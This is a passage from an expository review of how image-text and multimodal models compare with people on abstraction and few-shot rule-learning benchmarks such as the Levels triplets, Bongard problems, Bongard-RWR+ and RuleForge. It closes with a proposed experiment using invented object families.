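Captions and web text contain more of this knowledge, so they might help most where appearance is least informative. Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) found such a pattern in *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments*, an early report on the Levels triplets. They compared two supervised classifiers, two networks trained on images alone, without labels, and two trained on images with text. The image-text networks matched people best on the coarse triplets, which compare different kinds of thing, while the networks trained on images alone matched people best on the other two types.

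Two networks of each type are too few to separate the effect of text from the networks' other differences, and the fuller results from Muttenthaler and colleagues are mixed. DINOv2 beat the image-text network SigLIP by more than ten points on coarse triplets before any adjustment, but SigLIP led by 2.1 points after a linear adjustment fitted to people's THINGS choices. Born and colleagues also applied this kind of linear adjustment, which may partly explain their ranking.

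The reversal suggests that training with text put a lot of information about broad relations into SigLIP's embeddings without making it prominent. A one-shot readout that depends on raw distances would miss much of this benefit. In the monkey study, by comparison, the images that were hard for networks trained with text tended to be hard for people too, and the networks' readouts could use a hundred examples to identify the useful features.

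SigLIP, an image-text network, also comes in different sizes. The table shows how well the base version and the larger one that Muttenthaler and colleagues used as a teacher each agree with people.

| | Base SigLIP | Larger SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Telling one kind of object from another (class-boundary triplets) | 81.96% | 90.42% |
| Comparing three kinds of object (coarse triplets) | 46.88% | 50.24% |
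| Coarse triplets after linear adjustment | 68.17% | 68.03% |

The larger network gained 8.5 points on tasks where recognition was enough and 3.4 points on broad comparisons, but the 3.4-point gain disappeared after the adjustment. This fits Chen and colleagues' claim about parameters quite well. It doesn't show whether language helps, because both versions learned from text.

### Models that can name the category

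Multimodal language models can use language when they answer, as well as during training. Muttenthaler and colleagues showed the two Gemini models the three photographs in each Levels triplet in sequence and told the models to answer before explaining, so a written explanation could not guide the choice.

| Type of triplet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
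| Coarse | 55.0% | 61.3% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 58.8% | 61.3% | 65.9% |
| Class-boundary | 89.2% | 89.9% | 89.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on Flash most on the coarse triplets, the opposite of the pattern in the ImageNet classifiers. This is partly because Flash already matched the human level on class-boundary triplets and had little room to improve there. The two models also come from different generations, so size is not the only difference between them. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to human agreement on broad comparisons than on fine ones, so it is not generally weak at abstract levels.

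The networks trained on AligNet scored higher than Gemini on the coarse triplets, but they had learned from people's odd-one-out choices, while Gemini was given only the instructions. Agreement between people is therefore a fairer standard than the networks' scores for judging whether a model has human-like broad categories.

### Finding a rule from a few pictures

Bongard problems, which researchers use widely to test multimodal models, require a model to learn a rule from examples, whereas the Levels triplets require no learning. The computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published the first hundred problems in 1970. Each has six drawings that follow a rule and six that break it or follow a contrasting one, and the solver has to state the difference in words. One pair of rules is "elongated" and "compact".

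*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 99 of the original Bongard problems and compared their results with human results from Wüst and colleagues (2025).

| | Problems solved out of 99 |
|---|---|
| Average person | 47 |
| Average of the five best people | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with added programs | 51 |

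In the last version, Claude proposed several rules and wrote short programs to check them against the drawings, falling back on verbal reasoning when no program worked well. Even when given the correct rule and ten sorted drawings, GPT-4o classified 77.5% of the remaining drawings correctly and Claude 83.5%. Other failures came from failing to combine ideas. For example, the models could handle triangles and concave curves separately, but the system did not propose the rule "a triangle on the concave side of an arc".

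The problems have been in print for over fifty years, so their solutions may have been in the models' training data. Langenfeld and colleagues checked for this by swapping the two sides of each problem, which hardly changed the scores. The check is limited because the models were given the rule in that task, and a memorised pair of rules would still work after the swap.

Tests with photographs are closer to one-shot classification. In Bongard-OpenWorld, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model sees six photographs that fit an unstated idea, such as the top of a snow-covered mountain, and six that do not, then decides whether a new one fits. People were right 91% of the time and the best model 64%. Those figures are old, and the benchmark is now hard to rerun. *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought* (2026) reports that all the images could still be downloaded for only 44 of 200 test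 problems. At two answers per problem, that gives 88 answers, enough to estimate a model's accuracy only to within about ten percentage points.

A successor, *Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025), uses realistic generated pictures to show ideas from the original drawings. For example, an upright tree, a building and a standing person might all illustrate "vertical". The paper built 5,400 such problems and tested four openly available models on them. The best, InternVL2.5 with 78 billion parameters, picked the right idea from two options 91% of the time and from sixteen options 57% of the time. When it had to decide which side a new picture belonged to, it was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

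InternVL2.5 could evidently choose a description that fitted the pictures without being able to apply the idea to another picture. This is partly because the researchers drew the options from other problems, so a model could often rule out the wrong ones on general grounds.

On a version of the test with more varied pictures, InternVL2.5 sorted 55% of the new pictures correctly when it worked from the images and 67% when it worked from its own captions. The captions were based on the same images, so the images must have contained information that the model used less well in visual form. Pawlonka and colleagues also found that the idea was easier to identify when the pictures were more varied. InternVL2.5 chose correctly from sixteen options for 50% of the problems with the most similar pictures and 62% of those with the most varied ones. Xu and Tenenbaum's account predicts this, because varied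 examples rule out narrower ideas.

Accuracy generally rose with size within a family of models, but size predicted accuracy poorly across families. LLaVA-Next, with 110 billion parameters, and MiniCPM-o, with 8 billion, both scored 19% with sixteen options. Differences in design and training could therefore cancel a more than tenfold advantage in size.

*RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, the newest model in this line of work, in October 2026. Its problems use computer-drawn scenes with rules such as "more outlined than filled objects". One test set used single rules and others that had appeared in the training of the researchers' own models. The other combined familiar rules in new ways, so a scene had to meet two conditions at once.

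| GPT-6-Sol | Rules from the training set | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right rule from a list | 68.8% | 84.1% |
| Stated the right rule unaided | 21.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrote programs whose scenes obeyed a given rule | 85.4% | 83.4% |

GPT-6-Sol could recognise most of the rules and turn them into new scenes, but it rarely found them without help. The marking of stated rules may have been somewhat harsh, because a small language model judged the answers and a description with only one of the two conditions would not match the full rule. That judge agreed with people on 94% of a sample, so harsh marking probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

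Training on the benchmark helped unevenly. Afterward, a version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters stated 38.3% of the familiar rules correctly, well above GPT-6-Sol's score, but only 1.7% of the new combinations. Of the four models that Xu and colleagues trained, UniLIP did best on the new combinations, stating 16.5% correctly, compared with 0.2% before training and 5.3% for GPT-6-Sol. The other three stated less than 2% correctly.

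The latest evidence on current models uses drawn scenes and has no human score for comparison. For photographs of ordinary objects at several levels of abstraction, the latest result is an earlier one, from Gemini 2.5 Pro on Levels. Neither result shows how a later model would do.

### Known categories and new ones

A multimodal model could pass a one-shot test of clothing without learning a category from the labelled images. Suppose it sees a helmet labelled A, a truck labelled B and an unlabelled sock. It can recognise the three objects, classify the helmet and sock as clothing and the truck as a vehicle, and answer A. The model had already learned the category, and the helmet only showed which letter stood for it.

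A model can legitimately recognise a sock first and then infer that it is clothing from what it knows about socks. Rosch and colleagues thought that people do the same. The students in Xu and Tenenbaum's study likewise learned a new word, "fep", for a category they already had. A correct answer is good evidence that the model has a concept of clothing that covers socks and helmets, but no evidence that it could form an equally broad category it had no name for.

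To test that, experimenters could invent objects in several families that look different, such as tall spiky ones, flat round ones and long coiled ones. Every object would have a loose part and a fixed part, with the loose part inside the fixed one in half of the families and outside it in the rest. The model would get one labelled object from each half, and the test would use only objects from the remaining families. A separate test on new objects from the labelled families would show whether the model could recognise a family at all.

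One example would still not show whether the label meant the family or the broader group, so the experimenters would then add labelled objects from a second and third family and record how quickly accuracy rose. People would need to do the same trials. If a model sorted real clothing perfectly but stayed at chance on invented groups that people learned easily, its success on clothing would come from stored knowledge. If it learned the invented groups as fast as people did, it would also be able to build broad categories from examples.

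Even these groups would not be entirely new, since a model could describe them with familiar ideas such as "loose" and "inside". People build new categories from familiar ideas too. The invented objects would remove only the ready-made answer, and the model would have to find the combination of ideas that matters. GPT-6-Sol mostly failed to do this with the rules in the drawn scenes.
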